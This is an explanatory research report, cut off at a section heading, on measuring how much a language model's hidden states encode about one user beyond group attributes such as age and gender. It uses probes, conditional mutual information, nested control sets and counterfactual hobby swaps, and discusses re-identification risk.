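# Measuring what a language model's internal states encode about one person beyond demographic attributes

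## The question and the quantities it needs

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns a user's text into long lists of numbers before it replies. Researchers can often recover the user's gender, age or education from those numbers, sometimes when the user never mentioned them. These attributes describe groups, since many people share each one. A narrower question is how much researchers can learn from the numbers about one person beyond the groups that person belongs to. Few studies have tested this directly in a language model.

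Suppose two women in their thirties live in the same region, hold the same degree, and have each had a long conversation with the same model. One keeps bees and is restoring a canal boat. The other coaches a chess club and rarely writes a sentence longer than eight words. Their age band, gender, region and education don't distinguish them. How do the model's internal states after the two conversations differ because of who these women are?

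Two people's conversations contain different words, so the model's internal states will differ, but that difference may have little to do with taste or character. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a study of recommendation from written user profiles, clustered a model's internal states for 1,500 users and compared the clusters with the genre each user had reviewed most. The clusters followed the wording of the profiles and matched the users' most-reviewed genres no better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.0008 (about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match). The largest differences between two people's states can evidently come from phrasing, though clustering catches only the largest differences and could have missed a fainter trace of taste.

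### Internal states and probes

A language model represents each token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, as a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as two steps. An attention step mixes information across tokens, and then a small neural network, the MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. The value of this sum at a given layer and token is an internal state, also called a hidden state or activation, and written H. In GPT-OSS 20B, an openly downloadable model from OpenAI, H has 2,880 numbers for each token at each of the 24 layers.

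Anyone who measures H therefore has to pick a layer and a token. Many studies use the last token, which comes after everything the user wrote. Arora and colleagues traced how a model fills in the gender field of a made-up encyclopedia entry after the user has mentioned lifting heavy weights at the gym. They note that the model's inferences about its user do not appear at a fixed token position. A null result at one token doesn't rule out that the information is encoded at another.

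A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from H. They usually use a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight and adds up the products. A high total might mean "female" and a low one "male". The weights define a direction in the space of states, and the total measures how far along that direction a state lies. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe might compute the property itself from traces of the text in H, and its success would then reflect its own computation more than the language model's.

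### What probes have recovered so far

The clearest evidence on group attributes comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. They studied Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2 1B. To train the probes, they wrote 2,500 prompts in which a user states a gender (male or female), a race (Black or White) and a class (rich or poor). Each prompt also mentions someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbor, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "rich". They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages and added 500 prompts that disclose nothing about the user.

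For each attribute and layer, a linear probe then predicted the attribute from the model's state at the last token. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti score the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the best layer, the probes reached 0.995 for Magistral, 0.999 for Qwen, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for OLMo. These high scores are unsurprising because the users had stated their attributes.

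The harder test applied the same probes to prompts that gave only an indirect cue. When the user mentioned only a first name, the probe on Magistral recovered the gender that US census records associate with that name with an AUC of 0.989. For last names and race, the AUC was 0.984. When the user mentioned one of 50 occupations, the gender score rose with the real share of women in that job, with rank correlations between 0.785 and 0.866 in the three larger models. The class score followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.701 for GPT-OSS, 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested 59 items, including names, jobs, sports, foods and vehicles, that 398 American survey participants had placed on scales of gender, race and class. The GPT-OSS scores matched the participants' ordering for about 80% of item pairs on gender and race, and about 68%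 on class.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status on several hundred to over a thousand user introductions per attribute. Earlier probes for user attributes date from 2024. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) compares probes for explicit racial labels with probes for indirect cues such as a language or country. The two kinds of probe pick out some of the same neurons, but those for indirect cues are tied to particular places, such as Haiti and Nigeria for Black or African American. So the model keeps some of the indirect cue alongside the group label.

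These results leave the question about the beekeeper and the chess coach open. The occupation result concerns averages. The gender score after "I work as a nurse" tracks the share of women among nurses, and the sentence contains nothing that would let the probe tell one nurse from another. The prompts also don't correspond to real people, so there was no individual to recover. Even perfectly accurate probes for the three yes-or-no attributes could sort users into at most eight groups.

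Richer lists of attributes are not enough by themselves to describe one person. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* describes users by their knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, but these still define types of user. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) use 13 attributes, from continent to preferred kind of evidence, each with two to six preset values. They call part of the state "user-specific", meaning its deviation from the average over all users. In their three models, that average corresponds to a European man with a middle income. If a state differed from the average only because the user was an Asian woman, the difference would count as user-specific, although millions of people share both attributes.

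### Uncertainty in bits

Separating information about the individual from information about the group requires measuring both in the same unit. Information theory, the mathematics of messages that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, provides one, the bit. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) explains that gaining information is the same as losing uncertainty, and that a clue provides one bit each time it rules out half of the remaining probability. Identifying one of four equally likely colors therefore takes 2 bits, and identifying one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

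Entropy extends this to options that are not equally likely. It is the average number of bits that someone learns on finding out the answer:

Ent(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

If one color turns up half the time, another a quarter of the time, and two more an eighth of the time each, the outcome is easier to predict, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.75. Textbooks write entropy as H(X), but H already stands for the internal state here, so this report uses Ent(X). Ent(X|Y) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y.

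Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = Ent(X) − Ent(X|Y)

Mutual information measures how much knowing Y narrows down X. If the shape of a hidden object always rules out two of four equally likely colors, shape carries 1 bit about color. If shape and color are unrelated, it carries 0. Unlike a correlation coefficient, mutual information is above 0 whenever two variables are dependent, even if their relationship is nonlinear.

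### Splitting identity into group and person

Let P be the identity of the person who wrote the conversation, G that person's group attributes and H the model's internal state. I(H;P) is then everything the state reveals about who wrote the text. It is the wrong quantity for the question at hand, because it counts the group attributes as well. The right one is

I(H;P|G) = Ent(P|G) − Ent(P|G,H)

Call it residual specificity: the average number of bits by which the state narrows down the person for somebody who already knows the group.

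The total and the residual stand in a simple relation. A person fixes their own group; once one knows who wrote the text, nothing about the group remains to learn. Naming the person therefore costs the same number of bits in one step as in two steps, the group first and then the person within it:

Ent(P) = Ent(G) + Ent(P|G)

The same reasoning covers the uncertainty that is left after one has seen the state:

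Ent(P|H) = Ent(G|H) + Ent(P|G,H)

Subtract the lower line from the upper one. The left side becomes I(H;P), and the right side falls into two differences, one about the group and one about the person within it:

I(H;P) = I(H;G) + I(H;P|G)

This is a case of the chain rule for mutual information. *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* gives the general rule and states that conditional mutual information is never negative, so a negative estimate of the residual means there is an error in the estimation.

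Suppose 1,024 people are equally likely to have written a conversation, and that they fall into 32 groups of 32. Identifying the writer takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits: 5 to identify the group and 5 to identify the person within it. The table lists scores for different hypothetical internal states.

| What the state reveals | People still possible | Total bits | Bits about the group | Bits about the person within the group |
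|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group and nothing else | 32 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A habit that exactly one person in every group has | 32 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The group, plus a shortlist of four people in it | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| The exact person | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A state that reveals only the group carries 5 bits in total and none on the residual. Counting correct guesses of the writer is a cruder test that makes this state look better than it should. Guesses based on it are right once in 32 tries, compared with once in 1,024 for blind guesses, but the 32-fold improvement comes entirely from knowing the group. A state that reveals only the habit also carries 5 bits in total, all of them about the person within the group, so measuring only the total cannot distinguish the two states.

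Real groups differ in size, and some people are more likely to write than others. The equation still holds, though without the even halves. It does require that knowing the person determines the group, as it does for birth decade. The attributes in Holmov and colleagues' study do not meet this condition, because each label is the model's own multiple-choice answer about the user, which can change between conversations with the same person.

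The residual also depends on how many attributes G includes, because each added attribute moves its bits from the residual to the group part. The 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues use are coarse, but they allow about 2.8 million combinations. Many of those combinations will be rare or empty because the attributes overlap, but a list that long could still single out most of the 1,024 people in the example and leave almost no residual for any state to encode.

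### Present, readable, used

If a careful study of real users found a residual of 2 bits, it would show that the states contain person-specific information, but not that a simple reader can extract that information or that the model uses it.

Presence alone can be trivial to establish. If each person contributes one conversation, and no two conversations produce the same state, then each state corresponds to exactly one person. In the example, the residual would reach its maximum of 5 bits whatever the model had computed, and randomly scrambling the text into numbers would give the same result. A claim of presence means more when each person contributes several conversations and the link between state and person has to hold on a new one, or when the target is a fact about the person that different texts can convey.

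How much information can be extracted from a state depends on the reader, meaning the probe or other method used to extract it. Nothing computed from a state, including a probe's output, can carry more information about the person than the state does. This is the data-processing inequality, and it also holds within groups. A probe can easily recover less, so a related measure, usable information, includes the reader's limits in its definition. Holmov and colleagues found a large shortfall in probes trained on conversations that open with an explicit or stereotypical cue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar conversations (where 1 is perfect) but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural ones. Other linear probes, trained on natural conversations, scored 0.70 to 0.72 there, so simple readers could extract much of the information, and the cue-trained probes had learned the wrong directions.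 Part of the drop may come from the labels, however, because the correct answer in the natural conversations was the model's own judgment of the user, not a stated fact.

A probe can read information in a model's states that the model does not use. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports an example in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's states weakly encode the gender of the name signed at the end of a message, but changing the name had no effect on the model's outputs. The style of the message was readable with over 96% accuracy through to the last layer, and it did affect what the model wrote. This result comes from one model on one set of prompts, and the name might matter on others.

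To show that a model uses what its state encodes, researchers have to change the state and watch the output. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added the race direction from their probes to a model's states while the model guessed whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, and the guesses moved from one country to the other as they increased the strength. Representations that probes read about equally well can still differ in how well they steer a model. Holmov and colleagues compress the state to 128 numbers and find that probes read the compressed version about as well as the full one. But in Llama 3.1 8B, steering along directions from the compressed version flipped 78% of the model's answers about the user to the chosen value, against 21% for directions from the full state and 13% for random ones. Steering with the compressed version also flipped 37% of answers about attributes that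 nobody had targeted.

Extraction and use each imply presence, but use does not imply extraction, because a model may use information in a form that no linear probe picks up.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, come closest to a design that would work for individuals. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with demographic cues and one neutral, and asked five models for movie recommendations after each. The size of the difference between the two internal states correlated with how much the recommendations changed, at up to 0.87, but predicted the change poorly where the recommendations hardly changed. Removing the direction of that difference while the model wrote its answer could suppress the change, but removing one attribute's influence without disturbing another worked only for some models and attributes.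 All of their cues point to race, gender or age. To apply the method to one person, a researcher would replace the neutral conversation with one from another member of the same group, so that the beekeeping changes while age, gender, region and education stay the same.

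## Choosing what counts as the person and what to hold constant

To compare two members of the same group, researchers must choose a target and a control set before collecting data. The target is what the model's internal state should reveal about a person. The control set is the variables on which the people they compare must match. Depending on these choices, the same model and conversations can appear to hold a lot of person-specific information or none.

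### Three possible targets

The most direct target is the person's identity. A researcher collects several conversations from each of 32 people with the same demographic attributes, then trains a probe to predict from the model's internal states which of them wrote a new conversation. If the probe succeeds, the states encode something that recurs across one person's conversations and differs from other people's. That could be the person's values or a habit such as never using capital letters, and the probe's accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. A probe with one output for each of the 32 people also can't identify anyone else.

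A probe can also be used to predict a person's answers or ratings outside the conversation. For example, it might use the model's internal state during the beekeeper's chat about her boat to predict how offensive she finds an unrelated joke. Success would show that the state carries something about her that matters beyond that conversation. Research on "digital twins", models that imitate a particular person, also tries to predict such answers, but it scores the model's output rather than probing its internal state.

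Work on text alone suggests that what people write carries information about them beyond demographics. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), models predicted Reddit users' verdicts on social norms from what they had disclosed about themselves. Demographic disclosures predicted verdicts better than any other kind of disclosure, but five similar comments by the same user predicted them better still. However, a similar comment may just contain the user's opinion on the same subject.

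The target can also be one personal fact, such as whether the person keeps bees. If the measurement succeeds, we know exactly what the state encodes. But the result is trivial if the person mentioned their hives, and the fact doesn't distinguish them from other beekeepers.

Call the held-out answer or fact T. If the conversation reveals nothing about T except through who the person is, then

I(H;T|G) ≤ I(H;P|G)

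Predicting T therefore sets a lower bound on residual specificity, but failing to predict it does not set an upper bound. The lower bound may be low, because a yes-or-no fact carries at most 1 bit. Perfectly predicting whether someone keeps bees, for example, would account for at most 1 of the 5 bits needed to identify one person among 32.

The inequality does not hold if the answer and the conversation share something besides the person. Someone who chats and fills in a questionnaire on the same bad day may seem irritable in both.

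### The signal has to recur

For the same reason, one conversation per person is not enough. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) appended identical advice questions to real conversations and compared the answers of three models. Their advice on what salary to ask for differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. Where demographic groups differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged only $342.

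The topic of the conversation was the best predictor of the advice. Talk of luxury travel went with higher recommended salaries, and talk of budgets or job searches went with lower ones. The same woman could plan an expensive holiday in May and look for work in November, so variation that demographics don't explain doesn't necessarily reflect the individual.

A person-specific signal has to persist through such changes. Researchers can test this by training on a person's conversations about some topics and testing on later conversations about other topics, so that the beekeeper has to be recognizable even when she asks about a tax form. PRISM, one of the datasets that Neplenbroek and colleagues used, has 8,011 conversations from 1,500 participants, or about five each. Some were free chats, and others were about the participant's values or a controversial topic. Participants who had more than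 one kind of conversation would allow a modest version of the test.

### Controls that single people out

A set of control variables can be so detailed that it identifies individual people. The clearest example comes from research on annotators, who label texts for AI training data and often disagree. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) pooled five datasets in which 2,614 annotators had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's ratings from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

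The four attributes improved predictions in all five tasks when the texts were new but the annotators had appeared in training. The ID number improved predictions much more, and adding the attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. The attributes hardly helped with annotators who had not appeared in training. A model that had learned how college-educated women in their forties judge politeness should have been able to apply this to another such woman.

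To explain the large gains, Orlikowski and colleagues separated annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set from those with a common combination. The large gains were all among annotators with unique combinations, because their demographic attributes identified them individually, as an ID number would.

The same problem would distort a measurement of internal states. If only one person in the study has a given set of demographic attributes, those attributes already identify them, so the states can't add anything. In a study full of such people, everything the states reveal about individuals would be attributed to demographics.

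Orlikowski and colleagues did not measure internal states, and their model learned each annotator's habits from past ratings, not from anything the annotator wrote. To adapt their test, researchers would leave the language model unchanged, give it each person's conversations and train probes on its internal states. They would still split the data by person and compare unique with common profiles.

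People become unique quickly as attributes accumulate. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, start from a simple formula. If a combination of attributes has probability p, the chance that nobody else among n people shares it is

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that nobody else shares a person's combination of attributes is below 0.01% when the expected number of people with that combination is ten, about 37% when it is one, and about 90% when it is one tenth. In US census data on 3 million people, 78.7% had a unique combination of date of birth, local area, marital status and gender. Rocher and colleagues estimate that 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique on 15 attributes.

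*Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* gives population counts for the Pittsburgh area, which show how the choice of what to hold constant affects the residual. The last column is log₂ of the number of people left, which is the most information, in bits, that any internal state could add.

| Attributes held constant | People left | Maximum residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|
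| Aged 20–49 | 865,000 | 19.7 |
| Aged 20–49, female | 423,000 | 18.7 |
| Aged 25–29, female | 70,000 | 16.1 |
| Aged 25–29, female, Black | 6,500 | 12.7 |

A city still has thousands of people in the last row. A study of 2,614 people in the same proportions would have about 20 of them, and also matching on education and neighborhood could leave only one. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) lists annotators by gender, age band, ethnicity, education and continent. Even after rare profiles were removed, several of the remaining ones contain only one or two people.

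Researchers still disagree about how much demographic attributes predict a person's judgments. In the earlier study *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used toxicity ratings from 5,002 annotators. They gave a smaller language model a separate output layer for each annotator, then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The added layers brought no significant improvement and did no better than layers for randomly shuffled groups. The title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from a group average.

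Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) object in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that single attributes are too coarse and that about 20 ratings per person are too few to train a separate layer for each annotator. Their best model combined seven or eight attributes and reached an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.645 on the same toxicity data, compared with 0.543 for a model with separate annotator layers and no attributes.

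But they split their data by text, not by annotator. Judging from their counts, about two thirds of the toxicity annotators in the test set also appeared in training, as did all but one of the test annotators in a second dataset, on hate speech. Eight attributes can easily identify people, so the gain may come from recognizing individual annotators, as in *Beyond Demographics*. The gain also depends on the text encoder. On hate speech, their model beat a text-only model by 0.31 with one encoder, but by only about 0.01 with each of two others. A test on annotators absent from training would show whether the richer profiles predict anything about new people.

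### Controls that leave group information behind

Coarse controls can leave a false link in place, and a larger sample makes this error worse. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature correctly reduced it to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, because the ratings were a noisy measure of temperature. Over 10,000 repetitions, the analysis that used ratings found a link between ice cream sales and pool deaths 92% of the time.

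An age band is to age roughly what those ratings are to temperature. Women of 30 and 39 are both "in their thirties". If the states reflect age more finely than that, a probe can tell the two women apart, and the difference will look person-specific. Let F be a finer version of G, such as age in years in place of decades. The chain rule then gives

I(H;P|G) = I(H;F|G) + I(H;P|F)

The residual under coarse controls is the residual under fine ones plus I(H;F|G), the group information that the coarse labels missed.

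A large sample makes this leftover information easier to detect and to mistake for something else. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 30,000 participants and weak correlations of 0.2, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so 25% of the time with good measures and 76% with poor ones. They recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error along with the relationship of interest. These models require either several measurements of each attribute or a defensible guess at how reliable its measurement is.

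### Sounding typical of a group

Even an accurate label doesn't show how typical someone is of their group. Psychologists have treated category membership as a matter of degree since the 1970s, and *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) applies the idea to physical attributes. It scores each attribute by how strongly participants associate it with a gender, and separately by how far the top-rated gender is ahead of the next. In *Gender expression appraisals in introductory physics courses* (2026), students rated their own femininity and masculinity. The ratings varied widely among women and among men, and the two groups' ratings overlapped.

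Internal states appear to encode these degrees. One sign is that probe scores rose with the share of women in a user's occupation. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, when simulated users said nothing about their background but mentioned stereotypically Asian foods, drinks, hobbies or traits, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified them as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% for neutral items. When users stated their gender and then mentioned interests typical of another gender, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B got their gender wrong up to 38.6% of the time. The link Yan and colleagues found between internal shifts and changed recommendations also supports this, because they measured it among conversations with cues to the same group.

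Suppose the model represents the chess coach as masculine because she writes short sentences. A probe could then distinguish her from the beekeeper using only the gender direction, even though both are labeled "female". This difference would not single her out, because the model would represent many other women as equally masculine.

The remedy is to hold constant a continuous group score as well as the label. A researcher can train a gender probe on people outside the study, apply it to each conversation in the study, and call the result S. Because S comes from the state itself, the residual splits exactly:

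I(H;P|G) = I(S;P|G) + I(H;P|G,S)

Here I(S;P|G) is the part due to typicality, and I(H;P|G,S) is what the state encodes about the person beyond typicality. The same split works with several scores at once, such as scores for age, class and region.

Continuous scores have the same two weaknesses as labels. A very precise score can single people out. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) rates first names from 0 to 1 by how often men bear them, producing 2,761 distinct values, far too many for exact matching. Rounding to a few bands avoids this. A poor score leaves typicality in the residual, and probes do much worse on real conversations than on scripted ones. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on two models' internal states as the models processed real users' conversations. The best F1 scores were around 0.4 with all the categories of an attribute and around 0.7 with two balanced categories.

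Typicality may also be a lasting trait of the person. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) rates AI agents' language each week from 0 (masculine) to 100 (feminine) to track how it fluctuates. Applying the same procedure to people would show whether a woman's score is stable over time. If it is, it could reasonably count as part of who she is, so it is better to report I(S;P|G) separately than to discard it.

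### Topic and wording as stand-ins for the group

Holding a group constant requires comparing people who share it, because a model can often infer the group even after explicit attributes are removed from a text. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés, all listing English as the only language. The versions differed only in a short section on community involvement, activities and interests, which pointed to one of five ethnocultural backgrounds or to none. Nine models named the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They always named it when the cues were most explicit, and when the cues were faintest the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model. These results come from models' answers to constructed résumés, but information that a model can report must be present in its internal states in some form.

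*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that models respond more similarly to different groups signaled by the same kind of cue than to one group signaled by different kinds. If one woman's gender is signaled by her name and another's by her hobbies, the model's internal states may differ for that reason alone.

Conversation topic is the hardest case. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared pairs of users who did or did not share a group and a topic, with these average differences in the salary that Gemma 3 12B recommended:

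| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194, and changing the group adds $4 to $25. Most of the difference remains when both topic and group match. This remaining difference may not reflect the individual, because the pairs were matched on one attribute at a time and on broad topics, and nobody tested whether the differences recur for the same person.

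A conversation's topic also partly indicates the user's demographic group. Younger users ask about job searches more often, and conversations about job searches lead to lower recommended salaries. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to a statistical model of the advice, the influence of demographic attributes fell by a median of 15%.

This makes it hard to decide whether to control for topic. Age influences what people talk about, so controlling for topic removes some of the age information that a broad age band misses. But the beekeeper also talks about bees because she keeps them, unlike most women of her age and region, and controlling for topic removes that individual information too. The data can't separate the two. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that a variable can distort a relationship from outside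 or be a step in the causal chain, and that the correlations and the statistical test are the same in both cases. Researchers therefore have to decide on other grounds what causes what.

Controlling for a consequence of the group can even create a false link. Suppose people ask about pensions either because they are near retirement or because they are unusually cautious. Among those who ask, younger people will tend to be more cautious. A state that encodes only age would then predict caution, and the model would appear to have encoded caution as a personal trait.

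One solution is to assign the topics. In 19,981 of the 26,521 conversations in the other dataset that Neplenbroek and colleagues used, participants started from one of 560 prepared prompts. When two people open with the same request for cafés in Pondicherry, the opening reveals nothing about either of them, and later differences between their conversations are more attributable to the people themselves.

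### Reporting several control sets side by side

No single set of controls avoids all of these problems, so it makes sense to choose several nested sets in advance and report the residual under each.

| Added to the control set | What a fall in the residual would mean |
|---|---|
| Age band, gender, region, education | The state encodes these broad groups |
| Exact age, finer region, typicality scores | The broad labels had left group information behind |
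| Occupation, politics, moral values | The state encodes narrower groups, or the controls have begun to single people out |
| Conversation topic | The state encodes what the person talked about |

Researchers should report each residual together with the number of people in the study who no longer match anyone else on the controlled attributes. If the residual falls just as that number jumps, the controls have begun to identify individuals. Repeating the analysis only on profiles that many people share would confirm this.

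In the first three rows, adding a control can only lower the true residual or leave it unchanged. Controlling for topic can raise it, because one person discusses several topics, and their personal habits may be easier to detect when the subject matter doesn't vary.

Existing data limit how far down the table a study can go. *Who and What?* (2026) tabulates what four annotation datasets record about their annotators. All four record age and gender, but none records politics, occupation and moral values together.

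Suppose a study managed all four steps and found residuals of 3.0, 2.6, 1.9 and 0.4 bits. Someone who counts a person's choice of subject as part of who they are could fairly cite 1.9, while someone interested in what the state reveals about the beekeeper when she isn't talking about bees should cite 0.4.

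## Swapping personal details while keeping the group fixed

In real conversations, a user's topic, style and demographic group are correlated, and statistical controls only partly separate them. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by writing the conversations themselves. For example, they can write two versions of a conversation with the same woman in her thirties, making her a beekeeper in one and a potter in the other. They keep everything else the same and measure how much the model's internal state changes.

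Swaps of this kind, known as counterfactual prompts, are a standard way to test for demographic bias. Researchers usually change a group attribute and compare the model's answers, not its internal states. Most of the evidence below comes from bias tests or from studies of how models represent words, so it helps more with designing the measurement than with predicting its results.

### The procedure

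1. Write a base text, either a profile or a conversation, that gives the group attributes in fixed wording.
2. Write two versions that differ in one individuating detail. "My hobby is beekeeping" becomes "My hobby is pottery", with the same tone and the same number of tokens.
3. End both versions with the same unrelated request, such as how to remove a coffee stain.
4. Run the model on both versions and record its states at layers chosen in advance, at the tokens of the shared request.
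5. Subtract one state from the other. The result is the shift, and its length measures how far the state moved.
6. Repeat with many base texts, many pairs of details and several wordings of each.

The shared request matters because the states at "beekeeping" and "pottery" will differ simply because the words differ. The request's tokens are identical in both versions, so any difference in the states there must have come from the earlier text through the attention steps. Chatbot models process text from left to right, so the code can be checked by confirming that the states before the swapped word match apart from rounding error.

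A few of the numbers in a state are often far larger than the rest and would largely determine the length of any shift. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models represent words, deals with this by first dividing each number by its standard deviation.

### What to compare the shift with

Any edit to a text changes the model's internal state, so the size of a shift means little by itself. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows that a swap can mislead without a comparison. When the researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, and the two rates were statistically indistinguishable.

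The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the swap does, because the size of an edit can itself affect the model's answer. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. They therefore matched each paraphrase to its swap by the share of tokens changed, so a one-word swap is paired with a paraphrase that also changes one word.

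Three reference shifts put the detail swap in context:

| Comparison | First version | Second version | What the shift measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail swap | Woman, "My hobby is beekeeping" | Woman, "My hobby is pottery" | The effect of the detail |
| Paraphrase | Woman, "My hobby is beekeeping" | Woman, "My pastime is beekeeping" | The effect of rewording alone |
| Group change | Woman, "My hobby is beekeeping" | Man, "My hobby is beekeeping" | The effect of a group attribute |
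| Same swap, other group | Man, "My hobby is beekeeping" | Man, "My hobby is pottery" | Whether the detail has the same effect in another group |

Even if swapping a detail moves the state no further than a paraphrase does, the detail may still have an effect, because shifts have a direction as well as a length. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B's answers when it classified people as professors or nurses from their biographies. Swapping the person's gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, which was rarely enough to change the answer. With internal states, researchers can average the shift vectors over many base texts, so that shifts due to wording, which point in different directions, mostly cancel and any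 consistent effect of a detail such as beekeeping remains.

The method also needs a test it should pass easily. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male, and Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 87% of the time. The equivalent here is to end both versions with "What is my hobby?" If the states at that question don't differ much more than they do after a paraphrase, the researcher has probably picked the wrong layer or token.

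### Why paraphrases of one profile cluster

If a model represents a particular identity, different wordings of the same description should produce similar states. Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, tested this with a 609-word document that defines an AI agent's identity. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases by hand and compared them with documents for seven other agents, including a legal advisor and a fitness coach.

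In Llama 3.1 8B, the paraphrases did cluster. At layer 24 of 32, the average cosine distance (0 for vectors that point the same way) was 0.0070 among the original and its paraphrases, but 0.0221 between these and the other agents' documents. Vasilenko then paraphrased one of the control documents, which described a financial analyst called Sigma. Its versions were 0.0084 apart on average, compared with 0.0285 between different agents. Vasilenko concludes that paraphrases of any coherent document will cluster in language models generally.

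The original document's cluster was slightly tighter than Sigma's, which Vasilenko attributes to the original's richer description. But the original was also about four times as long, and Vasilenko averaged the states over all tokens, so differences in wording had more chance to even out. When Vasilenko used only the last token's state, the clustering disappeared. At layer 8, for example, the distances were 0.234 within the cluster and 0.238 between agents.

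These documents describe agents that the model is supposed to play, not users, but the same caution applies to user profiles. If seven versions of the beekeeper's profile are closer to each other than to the chess coach's profile, this may only mean that the two profiles have different content, which the researcher already knew.

### Crossing details with groups

The detail swap, the group change and the same swap in another group form a factorial design, in which every detail appears with every group. With two hobbies and two genders there are four combinations, and the researcher writes each of them in several wordings. Let M(d,g) be the average state for detail d and group g. It splits into four parts:

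M(d,g) = μ + α(d) + β(g) + γ(d,g)

Here μ is the overall average, α(d) is the effect of the detail across all groups, and β(g) is the effect of the group across all details. The interaction, γ(d,g), is what the combination adds beyond these two effects. Houghton and colleagues use this formula for words that can be both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", with the word in place of the detail and the part of speech in place of the group.

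Some invented numbers show what an interaction looks like. Suppose a researcher measures the states along a single direction:

| | Pottery | Beekeeping | Effect of beekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Man, if there is no interaction | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Man, if there is an interaction | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Even without an interaction between hobby and group, the state contains person-specific information, because it still separates the beekeeper from other women. In that case, it encodes the hobby in the same way for everyone.

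An interaction can come from group information alone. If the model associates beekeeping with men, mentioning the hobby will move its state for a woman toward "male", while its state for a man is already there and will move less. The detail would then have a smaller effect for men, as in the last row, although it reveals nothing about the individual beyond a gender stereotype.

Small interactions also arise from the way neural networks compute. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which the effects of word and class simply added up. Networks with a standard nonlinear step still showed a statistically detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The interaction was tiny, with a median of about 0.6% of the measured structure in the widest networks. Researchers could estimate how much interaction to expect in a language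 model by crossing the same hobbies with a label that has no social meaning, such as an odd or even customer number.

### Dividing the variance between group, person and wording

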